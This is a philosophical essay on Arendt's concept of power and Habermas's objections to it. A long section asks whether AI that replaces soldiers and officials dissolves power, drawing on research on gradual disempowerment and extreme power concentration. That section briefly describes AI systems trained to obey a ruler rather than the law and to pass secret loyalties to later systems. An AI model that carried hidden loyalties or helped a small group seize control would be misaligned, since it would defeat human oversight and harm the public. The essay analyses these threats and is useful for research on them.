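# Habermas's, Lukes's and realist critiques of Arendt's concept of power, and whether AI that replaces human cooperation dissolves power

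## What Arendt means by power

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-born political theorist who fled the Nazis and made her career in the United States. She held that power is people's ability to act together, and that rulers have it only while enough people back them. She distinguished it from violence, which one person with the right weapon can use and which erodes power. She developed the idea in *The Human Condition* (1958) and stated it most famously in *On Violence* (1970), a short book on the student revolts, the Vietnam War and the new enthusiasm for violence on the left. An earlier version of the book appeared in 1969 as *Reflections on Violence*.

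Few political scientists use the word "power" as Arendt does, and her concept has drawn much criticism. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, adopted much of it but thought that it left out strategy and hidden constraint. Steven Lukes (born 1941), a British social theorist and the author of *Power: A Radical View*, objected that her definition excludes the power some people have over others. Several kinds of political realist reply that rule rests on coercion and conflict. The dispute also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). If power consists of human cooperation, AI that replaces that cooperation would seem to dissolve power. Whether it would depends partly on whether Arendt was right about what power is.

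### The view she rejects

Arendt complained that theorists from left to right treat violence as nothing more than the most flagrant form of power. Her first example was the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who wrote that all politics is a struggle for power and that "the ultimate kind of power is violence". She thought Mills was echoing Max Weber, a founder of sociology. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whether that probability rests on money, charm, a loaded gun or anything else.

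Arendt attacked this view through its consequences. If the essence of power is getting commands carried out, as the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel held, then no power is greater than the gun's, since nothing gets faster compliance. It also becomes hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. The political theorist Alexander Passerin d'Entrèves had tried to mark the difference by describing power as force that law has "qualified". Arendt called him the only author she knew who saw why the distinction mattered, but thought he still ended up treating power as a milder sort of violence. She traced the mistake to the assumption that the great political question is "Who rules Whom?", which makes power, force, authority and violence seem to be different names for the means by which some people rule others.

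Arendt traced the assumption to the Greek habit of sorting governments by who rules, the biblical picture of law as commandment, and Jean Bodin's and Thomas Hobbes's theories of the sovereign state. But she also found a second, equally old tradition. The Athenians called their constitution an *isonomy*, a political equality among citizens, and the Romans spoke of the *civitas*. Eighteenth-century revolutionaries went back to both when they founded republics on the power of the people.

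Weber disagrees with Arendt less than she suggests. She quoted his definition of power (*Macht*) from a book by Robert Strausz-Hupé, and it is only part of his account. Weber found *Macht* too broad to be of much use in sociology and preferred the narrower *Herrschaft*, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. He thought every true case of *Herrschaft* involves some minimum of voluntary submission, and that ruling a large number of people normally takes a staff who carry out the orders and believe the ruler is legitimate. This is close to Arendt's view. They disagree about a case Weber mentions only briefly, in which a ruler's guards share his interests and his subjects are helpless. Weber thought such a ruler could drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards his subjects and still rule. In Arendt's terms, that ruler can use a great deal of violence but has only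 as much power as his guards give him.

### Acting in concert

Arendt defines power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". It belongs to a group, never to an individual, and lasts only while the group holds together. To say that a president is "in power" is to say that a certain number of people have empowered the president to act in their name. If those people withdraw their support, the president loses that power but remains as clever, rich and determined as before.

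People also cannot store power for emergencies, as they can weapons. Arendt wrote in the earlier book that power exists only in being actualized. It springs up between people when they act together and vanishes when they disperse. She thought the Greek *dynamis*, the Latin *potentia* and the German *Macht* all preserved this sense of something potential. She connected *Macht* with *möglich* ("possible"), not with *machen* ("to make").

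Power in Arendt's sense can last longer than this suggests. Markell (2011), in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*, showed that in her wording power vanishes when people disperse, which may be later than when they stop acting. Demonstrators who have finished marching but stay in the square still have power, and their staying turns a single outburst into a course of action that others can join. Markell's example was Tahrir Square in Cairo in 2011, where the protesters stayed so long that they had to organize food and waste disposal. Keeping power alive for years takes more than staying in one place. Bernstein (2011), in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, quotes a passage from her *On Revolution* in which people keep power in existence by "binding and promising, combining and covenanting". The Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* adds the laws, traditions and habits that sustain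 a community from one gathering to the next. A parliament or a civil service can therefore have power in Arendt's sense even on an uneventful day, provided that people are still prepared to uphold it.

She gave the neighbouring words separate jobs. Strength is what a single person or thing has by nature, and a group can always overwhelm it. Force is the energy that physical or social movements release, as in "the force of circumstances". Authority is the standing of a person or office that people obey without needing either coercion or persuasion, so that a father can lose it by beating his child and can also lose it by starting to argue. Violence is the use of implements to multiply strength and compel others; it needs tools, not numbers. (Her usage was not constant. In *The Human Condition* she had used "force" for much of what *On Violence* calls violence.)

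Bernstein defends these distinctions but concedes that at first sight they look arbitrary and match neither ordinary speech nor the usage of political theorists. He argues that they fit the rest of Arendt's thought about politics, in which citizens meet as equals and try to persuade one another. On this reading power is horizontal, arising among people rather than passing down from a ruler to the ruled. That may be so, but a reader who does not share the rest of her thought will want another reason to accept the distinctions. The best reason available is practical. The distinctions are worth keeping if they identify something that happens to governments and that the command theory would not lead us to expect.

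Many readers know Arendt's concept of power as "communicative" because speech and persuasion are so prominent in it. The term comes from Habermas. As Flynn notes in *Communicative Power*, Habermas borrowed her concept and reformulated it, and the label belongs to his version. Arendt's own phrase, "in concert", is broader. People can act in concert because they have talked a matter through, but also out of shared habit or enthusiasm, and the results can be bad. Arendt herself pointed out that a majority without constitutional limits can crush minority rights and suffocate dissent without violence. Her earlier view was darker. Brunkhorst (2006), in *The Productivity of Power*, argues that in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she described power as a process that feeds on itself, much as capital does, and ends by destroying the state. She did not credit power with the capacity to found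 anything until *The Human Condition*.

### Support, numbers and implements

Arendt distinguished the support people give to laws from the unquestioning obedience a robber gets with a knife, even when the outward behaviour looks the same. Support continues the consent that brought the laws into existence, and it gives institutions their power. It is less dependable than fear of a knife because people can always question and withdraw it, but institutions "petrify and decay" once people stop upholding them. Arendt took this to be the meaning of James Madison's remark that "all governments rest on opinion". She applied it to monarchies as much as to democracies, since even a tyrant needs people to help him use violence.

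Arendt argued in an appendix that laws can rest on support and still need punishments, because some people want to make an exception for themselves without withdrawing their support. A thief, for example, still expects the government to protect what he has just stolen. She suggested that laws in general resemble the rules of a game, which players follow because they want to play. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can opt out of living under laws. Arendt admitted that everyone is born into a community with existing laws and obeys them first of all because there is no other way to join it. Support then includes people who never had an alternative as well as people who agree with their institutions, and it is far from obvious that both give a government the same power.

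Arendt argued that power always needs numbers, while violence can up to a point do without them because it relies on implements. The extreme form of power is "All against One", and the extreme form of violence is "One against All", which is impossible without instruments. She thought only robot soldiers could entirely remove the need for human helpers. She took from Montesquieu the corollary that tyranny is the most violent and least powerful form of government.

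By "numbers" Arendt means more than a head count, since a majority can leave its power unused. Her example is a handful of unarmed students who break up a lecture although most of the class has voted for normal teaching. In her view, the majority has declined to use its power. Nobody will do more for the lecture than raise a hand in a vote, and the amused onlookers, she says, are already the disrupters' latent allies.

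The example helps reconcile two of Arendt's statements that conflict as they stand. In *On Violence*, she makes a government's power proportional to the number of people who share the opinion behind it. In *The Human Condition*, she had called power astonishingly independent of numbers, since a small but well-organized group can rule a large empire almost indefinitely. Probably the most charitable reading is that power depends on how many people are prepared to act together, compared with how many their opponents can organize. A few thousand who hold together can then outmatch millions who do not, which is also how she explained the rule of masters over more numerous slaves. But this reading implies that a government may need many fewer supporters than phrases like "the living power of the people" suggest, so long as everyone else remains divided.

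### France in May 1968

Governments have always had far more weapons than their subjects, yet some revolutions succeed. Arendt thought the command theory could not explain this. A government's advantage in weapons lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use them, and their willingness depends on opinion and on how many people share it.

Her fullest recent example was France in May 1968, when a student rebellion that she thought relatively harmless, and that aimed only at an outdated university system, brought the machinery of government and the big party bureaucracies close to collapse. President Charles de Gaulle formally commanded the army, so if power were the effectiveness of command, he would only have needed to give the order. Instead he travelled to Germany to see General Jacques Massu and the other French generals there. "If commands had been enough," Arendt wrote, "he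 would never have had to leave Paris." On her reading, he went to seek the generals' support, and he obtained it by making concessions.

She listed the concessions she thought de Gaulle had made in return for the army's support. These were an amnesty for General Raoul Salan, who had helped to lead a revolt against de Gaulle over Algeria, and the return of two other enemies from the same conflict, the politician Georges Bidault and a Colonel Lacheroy. She acknowledged that the purpose of the visit was controversial and that little had come out about the negotiations. She inferred the bargain from what happened afterwards. The journey is firmer evidence, but it shows only that de Gaulle did not feel sure of the army.

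The French government's power collapsed in May 1968, but no revolution followed. Arendt explained that a collapse of power makes a revolution possible but not certain, because somebody has to be ready to take over the responsibility, and only de Gaulle was. The case is good evidence for her distinction between support and obedience, since de Gaulle had every formal right to command but still had to bargain. It is weaker evidence that governments rest on the people at large, because the support he went to Germany to find was the army's.

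### Violence against power

"Power and violence are opposites", Arendt concluded, and where one rules absolutely the other is absent. She thought violence would usually win a head-on clash with power, and she expected that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler. But she held that violence can only destroy power, never create it. Nothing gets obedience faster than a gun, but a gun cannot make people act together of their own accord.

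Part of this is true by definition. If power is acting in concert, then compelled behaviour is not power, however useful it may be to whoever compels it. A conqueror whose grandchildren rule a loyal population is not a counterexample, because Arendt would say the power began with the loyalty. The other part, about what violence does to people over time, could turn out to be false. Here Arendt again relied on Montesquieu, who had seen that tyranny rests on isolation. The tyrant is cut off from the subjects, and fear and suspicion cut the subjects off from one another. People this isolated cannot combine either against the ruler or for the ruler's purposes. Crafts and arts may flourish under a tyrant who leaves people alone, but joint public action does not.

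Her extreme case was Stalin's Soviet Union. Terror, in her sense, is the form of government that arises when violence has destroyed all power and then stays in control. It depends on informers, who might be anyone, and eventually turns on the regime's own supporters, because the regime fears even their power. Arendt believed that Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because officials had come to see that it was leading to the paralysis of the whole country, rather than to an uprising, which terror is very good at preventing. She offered this as the most compelling of several explanations, but cited no documents for it. She saw the reverse during the Second World War, when the emergency led the regime to ease police terror and people could again gather enough power to defeat the invader.

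Arendt made a related distinction between legitimacy and justification. Power gets its legitimacy from the past act of coming together that founded the group. Violence is never legitimate, in her view, but it can sometimes be justified by a future end, and the justification becomes less plausible the further off that end is. Violence in self-defence is easy to justify because the danger is present.

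Arendt acknowledged that real governments are mixtures, and warned that her distinctions "hardly ever correspond to watertight compartments in the real world". She thought power and violence usually occur together and are very rarely found in pure form. Power also shades into authority. When the doors of a New York subway train failed and the transit staff asked the passengers to get off, they refused, which stopped the line for four hours and delayed more than fifty thousand people. On an ordinary day the passengers would have complied, and nobody would have asked whether authority or organized power lay behind the request.

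Arendt's warning that the pure types almost never occur protects her from the charge of naivety, but it also means that her argument depends on how they combine. She claimed that wherever power and violence appear together, power is "the primary and predominant factor". Her definitions cannot establish this. A police force both acts in concert and holds weapons, and someone who accepts all her distinctions can still ask which of the two does more to keep a government in place. She put power first because weapons are useless once the people holding them stop obeying orders. That is a claim about how rulers get things done, and it could be true of every government so far and false of a later one.

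## The argument that AI dissolves power by replacing human cooperation

Arendt claimed in *On Violence* that power predominates over violence. She wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, since they might allow one man with a push button to "destroy whomever he pleased".

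Arendt had already mentioned robot soldiers near the start of the book, in a discussion of war between states. The British engineer Meredith Thring had predicted in 1968 that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong by at least half a century. Arendt listed his forecast alongside biological weapons that would let small groups upset the strategic balance. She concluded that such inventions were reversing the relationship between power and violence, and that a weak country might soon be able to destroy a strong one. A few pages earlier she had mocked strategists for treating their hypotheses as "facts" after a few paragraphs, yet she introduced Thring's forecast with the words "we know".

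In her remark about the push button, Arendt wrote that robot soldiers could end the *ascendancy* of power over violence, meaning that violence might then prevail, but not that power would cease to exist. Citizens who stood together against a robot army would still have power in Arendt's sense until the robots scattered or killed them. Her nearest real example was Czechoslovakia in 1968, where unarmed people resisted Soviet tanks. She saw it as a textbook confrontation between violence and power in their pure states, and thought domination in such a case was difficult but not impossible to achieve.

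Governing people also takes more than the ability to destroy them. A button that kills cannot collect taxes, run a hospital or find out who is plotting. Fear of it would secure obedience, but most of what governments do requires people to keep working, and in Arendt's time only other people could organize that work. She noted that foreign occupiers immediately look for local collaborators. Robot soldiers would replace the army and perhaps the police, but AI might also replace the collaborators, clerks, tax inspectors and informers, which would extend Arendt's exception from fighting to governing.

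Arendt's definitions barely allow for a regime without any power. On the page after her passage on robot soldiers, she calls power the essence of all government, which would mean that such a regime is not a government. Yet she also counted rule by terror, under which no power survives, as a form of government.

Roger Berkowitz applied her remark to drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He thought drones could remove a limit on how much violence a government can use, whereas General Stanley McChrystal had argued that they were just new tools for an old activity. The limit exists because a government that uses violence to make up for lost support loses still more support, and eventually has too few people left to do its work. A ruler with robot soldiers has fewer helpers to lose, so the limit no longer applies to him.

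### Four premises and two conclusions

Arendt never argued that machines would dissolve power. The dissolution argument combines her definition with claims about how far rulers have depended on people, what AI can do, and what happens to people whom rulers no longer need. It has four premises:

- Definition premise: power exists only where people act in concert.
- Dependence premise: rulers can get things done only through the cooperation of many people.
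- Substitution premise: AI can supply what those cooperating people supplied.
- Effect premise: people whose joint action no longer affects rule lose the ability to act in concert.

If all four are true, it seems to follow that what rulers command is no longer power, and that citizens lose their power too. These two conclusions rest on different premises.

The conclusion about rulers uses the definition, dependence and substitution premises. The dependence premise has to describe only the world so far, because if rulers could never do without many people, AI could not replace those people. Even then, the conclusion does not follow, because a government that can do without support thanks to AI may still have that support. An elected government might automate its tax office and its army and remain as popular as before. It would still have power in Arendt's terms, but losing that power would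 no longer stop it from governing.

The substitution premise also treats two things that people supply, labour and support, as one. A tax inspector does a job and, by turning up to do it, helps to uphold the tax office. AI can do the job but cannot provide the support, which only people can give or withdraw. Severini (2026) similarly argues in *War by Other Means* that machines may completely replace human labour in factories and armies but not in politics. But a ruler who can get the work done without people's support does not need a substitute for it.

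The argument so far does not show that citizens lose power. Suppose that AI runs a country's ministries, army and police, and that ten thousand people there meet every week to run food banks and argue about politics. By the definition premise they have power, because they act in concert. The government does not need them and may ignore them, but that only shows that they have no influence on it. The conclusion that they have lost their power also requires the effect premise.

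The effect premise is plausible as a tendency, since people are less likely to organize a demonstration they expect to achieve nothing, and the habit of organizing fades without use. But it seems false as a general rule, because people have kept up churches, clubs and underground newspapers for decades under governments that ignored them or tried to suppress them.

A government could destroy its citizens' power directly. Arendt thought Stalin's government had done this with the help of informers, and AI surveillance could do the informers' job. But citizens would then lose their power because the government had broken up their groups, not because their groups had stopped mattering. A defender of the dissolution argument must either show that the loss follows from replacement itself or predict that rulers who no longer need people will turn on them.

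Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss of power becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. This suggests a limit on the effect premise, since citizens who can still vote to undo the automation of their civil service have a reason to go on organizing.

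### Institutions that needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) defend something close to the dependence premise. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests fairly well because they could not run without people. People exercise some control explicitly, by voting or boycotting companies, and some implicitly, because institutions rely on their labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

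States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need pushed governments to become more inclusive. Depending on soldiers and police limits a government in two ways. The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, since they could overthrow it or stand by while others did, and any of them can refuse an order. Replacing soldiers and police with AI could weaken both limits. If AI also came to produce most of a country's wealth, the government could live off taxes on AI profits, much as some governments live off oil.

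On this account, nobody has to plan the change. Governments would automate to keep up with rival states and to save money. They would also do so because AI officials, if their makers controlled them successfully, would not take bribes or build their own power bases. Attempts to protect people could make matters worse, because if AI took over most work and the state supported everyone from the proceeds, the economic leverage that people used to have over the state would pass to the state.

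The evidence for this is mostly historical and mostly concerns what governments did while they needed people. Kulveit and colleagues have to infer what would happen if governments no longer needed them. The inference is reasonable, but governments may have had other reasons for extending rights, and people who can still vote can use their votes to resist.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has studied the same change from the side of those who would gain from it. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, she notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever leads such an undertaking has to convince a great many people that it is good, or at least acceptable, but a leader with a workforce of AI systems would not. Hadshar expects power to become concentrated through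 some mixture of AI-assisted seizures of institutions, private wealth large enough to bypass governments, and a decline in most people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate against it. The decline in understanding would damage citizens' power in Arendt's sense, because people who don't know what is happening will have trouble acting together in response.

Power could become extremely concentrated even in a country that still holds elections. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar imagined this happening in the United States. In this scenario, biased AI systems run by technology companies help the parties pick candidates. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and they accept the arrangement because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment. These voters may well support their institutions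 in Arendt's sense, but they can no longer change anything by withdrawing that support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a harsher possibility, in which a dictator builds a totally loyal force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings.

These authors all use "power" differently from Arendt. Hadshar's profile is about "the power to get stuff done", which one person with enough machines could have. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people can command resources and influence outcomes, and they count an institution as aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. In one of their examples, farmers, shippers and baristas provide coffee because consumers have money to spend, and consumers have money mainly because they do useful work. Millions of people influence the coffee trade this way without acting in concert, so Arendt would not have said they have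 power.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is even further from Arendt because it treats power as something individuals have, which she denied. It proposes a goal for AI systems that measures the power of each human $h$ in a situation $s$ as a number $I_h(s)$ and combines everyone's numbers into an aggregate. The aggregate rises when power passes from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, and adding one all-powerful person leaves it unchanged.

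People could therefore lose influence while keeping power in Arendt's sense, like the ten thousand who run food banks under an automated government. Conversely, if AI made each person richer and more capable alone, and people stopped meeting and organizing, $I_h(s)$ could rise for everyone while power in Arendt's sense declined. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, rulers who automate will have less reason to serve people, but it would take a further argument to show that people can no longer act together.

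### What AI has replaced so far

The clearest evidence on the substitution premise comes from weapons, because the war in Ukraine has given both armies strong reasons to develop fighting machines. Severini describes an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which a Ukrainian brigade used ground robots with machine guns and several kinds of drone to overrun Russian positions, clear mines and set up a defensive perimeter, with no Ukrainian on the battlefield. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone 2026) reported in February that machines held more and more of Ukraine's front line. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (UNITED24 Media) reported that Ukrainian ground robots were carrying out more than 25,000 missions a month by August, though that figure includes supply runs and evacuations as well as combat.

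*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) recounts how three aerial drones and two ground robots near Dobropillya killed a five-man Russian squad that had expected to hear troops coming. Such attacks do not always work. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported in November that Russian drones had defeated that robot assault.

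People were steering the machines at Lyptsi and Dobropillya. Ukrainian operators control many of their ground robots through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and need a reliable connection. Both sides have also used fully autonomous drones, and Severini writes that some of these have killed soldiers. Noone explains that autonomy is harder on the ground because even drones with the latest machine vision have trouble crossing the churned-up land between the lines. So far the machines have mostly replaced soldiers' physical presence at the front. Someone still has to be willing to attack, and a drone operator can refuse an order just as a rifleman can.

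Full autonomy would remove that chance to refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will favour AI because it is faster and potentially cheaper than human operators. It argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow human disobedience. It also suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

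Even a fully autonomous front line would only partly test the substitution premise. The Ukrainian robots attack enemy soldiers in known positions, but a ruler who wanted to do without support at home would need machines that could police a city for years, tell a conspirator from a bystander, and deal with people who obey slowly or badly. The reports from Ukraine contain no evidence that robots can do this.

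AI has also taken over some of the work of military staffs. Palantir, an American data company, supplied software that helped Ukrainian forces follow Russian positions in real time and pick out targets during their 2023 counteroffensive. The United States used planning software called Project Maven in its war with Iran. Google helped to build Maven, Palantir took it over, and the AI company Anthropic later augmented it. But Severini adds that armies find such software hard to adapt or replace without its developers. Palantir regularly sends its engineers to work alongside the people who use its products. Automating the work of planners has made armies depend on a smaller group of engineers.

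In civil administration, the substitution premise requires AI that leaves no official able to stop a decision. Kulveit and colleagues noted in early 2025 that AI was already helping to draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and thought it might one day write legislation and decide court cases. An AI system that drafts a thousand eviction orders for an official to sign replaces many clerks, but the official can still refuse to sign. If the system issues the orders itself and robots carry them out, no official can refuse. How close a government is to having such a system therefore cannot be judged by counting the office tasks AI can do.

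### The people who remain

The most serious objection to the dissolution argument is that the people who own, build and direct these machines must still work together. If a few thousand executives, engineers and operators can run a country's army and administration, they act in concert, and by the definition premise they have power. AI would then have concentrated power without dissolving it. Arendt left room for this possibility when she noted that a tyrant's helpers may be rather few.

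Severini gives examples of how much a small group can already withhold. Elon Musk denied Ukraine the use of Starlink in the waters around Crimea. During the war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription that American drones needed, and each drone ended up costing twice as much. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. Severini also doubts that governments could solve the problem by nationalizing such companies, because their value lies in their capacity to innovate as organizations, and the staff could leave. This is close to Arendt's view of power, because a state that seizes a company's offices and computers cannot also seize its employees' willingness to work together.

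The Google case also shows how little such a refusal may achieve. The protesters got Google to withdraw, but Palantir took over much of the work, and Maven grew from a $70 million contract into a $1.5 billion programme. A helper's refusal can stop a ruler only if the ruler cannot soon find another person, or a machine, to do the job.

Berkowitz anticipated the objection in 2013. He granted that someone must build, program and maintain drones, but he thought programmers and electricians would find their jobs much easier to justify than soldiers and secret agents do. Protests by Google's employees are some evidence against him, although protesting at an American company takes less courage than protesting under a dictator. Even if he is right that these helpers are less likely to refuse, that does not show that a ruler can do without them.

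A better reply is that the helpers may have to cooperate only once. A ruler needs soldiers to keep obeying, and they can change their minds at any time, whereas engineers do much of their work in advance. *Extreme power concentration* describes AI systems that their makers train to obey a head of state instead of the law, and others with secret loyalties that they pass on to later systems. Once such systems could run and repair themselves, it would be too late for the engineers to change their minds. Unlike power in Arendt's sense, a robot army can be stored, and very few people would be needed to use it.

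The more of the group's own work AI can do, the smaller the group could become. Hadshar expects AI systems to replace employees inside the leading companies and governments as well. In her less extreme scenarios, a fairly broad set of organizations ends up in charge, while in the most extreme ones only a handful of people do. Even a handful of people who need one another would have power in Arendt's sense. Rulers would lack such power only if one person could run everything without any willing helpers, like Arendt's man with the push button, or if no person was in charge.

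Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it the most tyrannical form of government, because no one is left to answer for what it does. The more extreme scenarios in *Gradual Disempowerment* resemble this, with politicians relying on AI to advise them, write legislation and tell them what the law is, until the important decisions no longer depend on politicians either. If that happened, the objection would fail, because no small group would be left to hold power. Neither the war in Ukraine nor Project Maven is an example of this, because in both cases identifiable people own the machines and decide how to use them.

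Whether the group's members have power in Arendt's sense may matter little to everyone outside the group. Hadshar told Qureshi that the need for many willing helpers has always limited what a coup leader, a company or an invading army can attempt. With AI, a small group could carry out a plan that most people find abhorrent.

The group might not be secure, however. Small forces have seized governments before, but according to *Extreme power concentration* they did it by persuading other troops not to intervene, and de Gaulle had to win over his own generals in 1968. An automated army might change hands without such persuasion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyber-attack can disable a country's weapons or give the attacker control of them. Someone could therefore take over a state by outmanoeuvring its rulers, without winning over any soldiers.

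## Habermas's first objection: power can be won and used strategically

Habermas thought Arendt's concept of power had no room for strategy, such as outmanoeuvring a rival. He made this objection in an essay published in the German monthly *Merkur* in October 1976, ten months after Arendt's death, and in English translation in *Social Research* in 1977. The essay is also in his collected portraits of philosophers, published in English as *Philosophical-Political Profiles* (1983) and in Spanish as *Perfiles filosófico-políticos* (1984).

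Habermas owed Arendt a good deal. Kohn's *La dicotomía violencia-poder* (2009) quotes a note in which he says he learned from her where a theory of communicative action had to begin. He was slow to acknowledge the debt. Verovsek's *A Case of Communicative Learning* (2019) reports that her name appears only three times in his first book, a 1962 study of the public sphere, although in 2011 he credited *The Human Condition* with "essential stimuli" for it.

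The essay explains and defends Arendt's concept at length before criticizing it. Habermas compares it with the concepts of Weber and the American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1902–1979), then reconstructs it from *The Human Condition*. He follows Arendt's account of two extreme cases, the destruction of political freedom under totalitarian rule and the founding of freedom in revolutions. He has little objection to the concept being partly an ideal, but he thinks Arendt stays too close to Aristotle and the Greek city, which kept public business apart from the household, and so she imagines a politics without welfare policy or administration. Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, quotes Habermas's verdict that no modern society could conceivably take this path. Habermas traces her neglect of strategy to the same attachment to the Greeks.

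### Weber, Parsons and Arendt

Weber, as Habermas reads him, starts from a person, or a group acting as one, who chooses a goal and then the means to reach it. If success depends on what someone else does, the person needs a way to influence that decision, such as making a threat, persuading the other person or rearranging their options. Someone who has such means has power in Weber's sense.

Parsons defined power as the general capacity of a social system to get things done in the interest of collective goals. This sounds closer to Arendt, because the goals are collective and leaders need the members' backing. Habermas thought it was Weber's idea on a larger scale, with a whole society in place of the individual who pursues a goal. Parsons could put backing and coercion under one heading because both help a society to reach its goals. But a flood wall gets built whether the residents convinced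 one another that they needed it or the mayor frightened them into paying, and Habermas thought Parsons's concept lost that difference. (Lukes had already criticized Parsons for a different omission, the power that some people have over others.)

Arendt starts from people trying to agree on what to do. Habermas took her to mean by power "the potential of a common will formed in noncoercive communication", in the English wording that Flynn quotes. He also offered an explanation of why such agreement has force. People are convinced by a statement only if they think it true, and by a rule only if they think it right, so even a manipulator has to supply what look like good reasons. People who have convinced one another will therefore keep to a plan when nobody is watching, while those who have only given in to a threat may not.

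Habermas praised Arendt for explaining where power comes from. Weber's definition covers a tax collector who gets money out of a reluctant farmer, but it does not explain how the tax office came to exist or why most farmers regard its demands as binding. This criticism is a little unfair to Weber, who knew that rulers need a staff who believe in their legitimacy. But he treated that belief mainly as something rulers rely on, whereas Arendt asked how people come to share it.

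### Instrumental, strategic and communicative action

The objection depends on a distinction between three types of action. The first, instrumental action, works on things. A cyclist who patches a tyre acts instrumentally, since she could do it alone and succeeds if the tyre holds air.

A person acts strategically when he pursues success by influencing the decisions of other agents, whom he treats as opponents or means. For example, a man selling a used car might mention another buyer to hurry his customer. Like the cyclist, he wants a result, but his depends on the customer's choice, so he has to work out what she will believe and how she will respond.

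In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding through speech. Flatmates act this way when they discuss who should clean the kitchen until everyone thinks the arrangement is fair. They also want a clean kitchen, but each is prepared to drop a demand if the others show it is unreasonable.

The same words can serve either purpose. If another buyer exists and the seller mentions him so that the customer can decide with all the facts, the remark is communicative action. If the seller has invented him, the deception works only because the customer takes the remark for honest information. Freddo (1995), in *Poder e violência como ação estratégica*, lists what this kind of deception requires: the speaker knows what is certain, knows that his own statement is not, wants the listener to accept it anyway, and wants to pass for truthful. Freddo thinks managers do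 something similar when they keep up an appearance of free discussion in a company that has already decided what its employees should want.

But strategy need not involve lying. A party that spends its money in the closest districts and ignores the safe ones treats voters as a means to winning, and it can do so openly. Most strategy in democratic politics is open in this way, which is why Habermas could regard it as a normal part of politics rather than a corruption of it.

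### The objection step by step

Habermas began by separating three things that Arendt conflates when she writes about power. People *generate* power when they form common convictions about how to live together and found institutions on them. Politicians and parties compete to *acquire* and keep power. Those who win office then *use* power to govern. Rough examples are, respectively, a constitutional assembly, an election campaign and a finance ministry.

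Habermas next argued that acquiring and using power are largely strategic. A campaign manager looks for the other party's weaknesses rather than asking whether it might be right. A finance minister deciding how heavily to fine tax evaders has to estimate how they will react, but doesn't need their agreement. Using power is perhaps less clearly strategic, since ministers also consult and persuade, but they have to be able to act on a decision when persuasion fails.

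Habermas then argued that these activities belong to politics. Modern states have institutionalized the contest for office, with a legal opposition, competing parties and the right to strike. Keeping others from pursuing their interests has always been one way to gain and hold power, and a theory that leaves this out misses much of what politicians do. A concept of power that covers only how people generate it is therefore incomplete.

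Habermas criticised Arendt without concluding that Weber had been right. In the summing-up that Kohn quotes, he faults her for identifying politics with people who talk and agree in order to act together, and the usual theory for describing only how people compete for power and share it out. He thought theorists from Hobbes to the economist Joseph Schumpeter had confused power with victory in the contest for it. Winning an election gets someone into an office, but it does not create the office or make people regard its orders as binding. Habermas agreed with Arendt that anyone who holds or uses power draws on institutions that rest on common convictions.

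Habermas also offered an explanation of why Arendt overlooked strategy. *The Human Condition* divides active life into labour, which keeps the body alive, work, which makes durable things, and action, which goes on between people. Strategy fits none of these comfortably, because it goes on between people but aims at a result, as work does. According to Habermas, Arendt modelled strategy on warfare, which the Greeks conducted outside the city walls and left to experts. A general moving troops resembles a carpenter handling tools, so she treated strategy as violence or as mere instrumentality, and either way it fell outside politics. Habermas replied that strategy is a form of social interaction, just as communicative action is, and that it was common inside the city too.

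### Did Habermas misread her?

Habermas's distinction between generating, acquiring and using power is hard to fault. His critics have mostly attacked his account of what Arendt thought.

Habermas was plainly wrong about what Arendt meant by violence. He says that she reserves the word for what Weber calls power, including success through persuasion or a clever manipulation of options. Kenney points out that she confined violence to the use of implements and regarded persuasion as the typical form of political life. She also thought that a majority could crush dissent without violence, so she can't have believed that all pressure on other people is violent. Her German edition may have encouraged the mistake, because it uses *Gewalt* for violence, and *Gewalt* can also mean force or coercion in general.

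Kenney reports that the American philosopher David Luban, in *On Habermas on Arendt on power* (1979), accused Habermas of replacing action with communication. Luban argued that this substitution blurs several of Arendt's distinctions and that Habermas's essay contains more of his own thought than of hers. If Luban is right, part of Habermas's objection fails, because people who act in concert do more than agree. They also march, block roads and run soup kitchens, which is already a way of using power.

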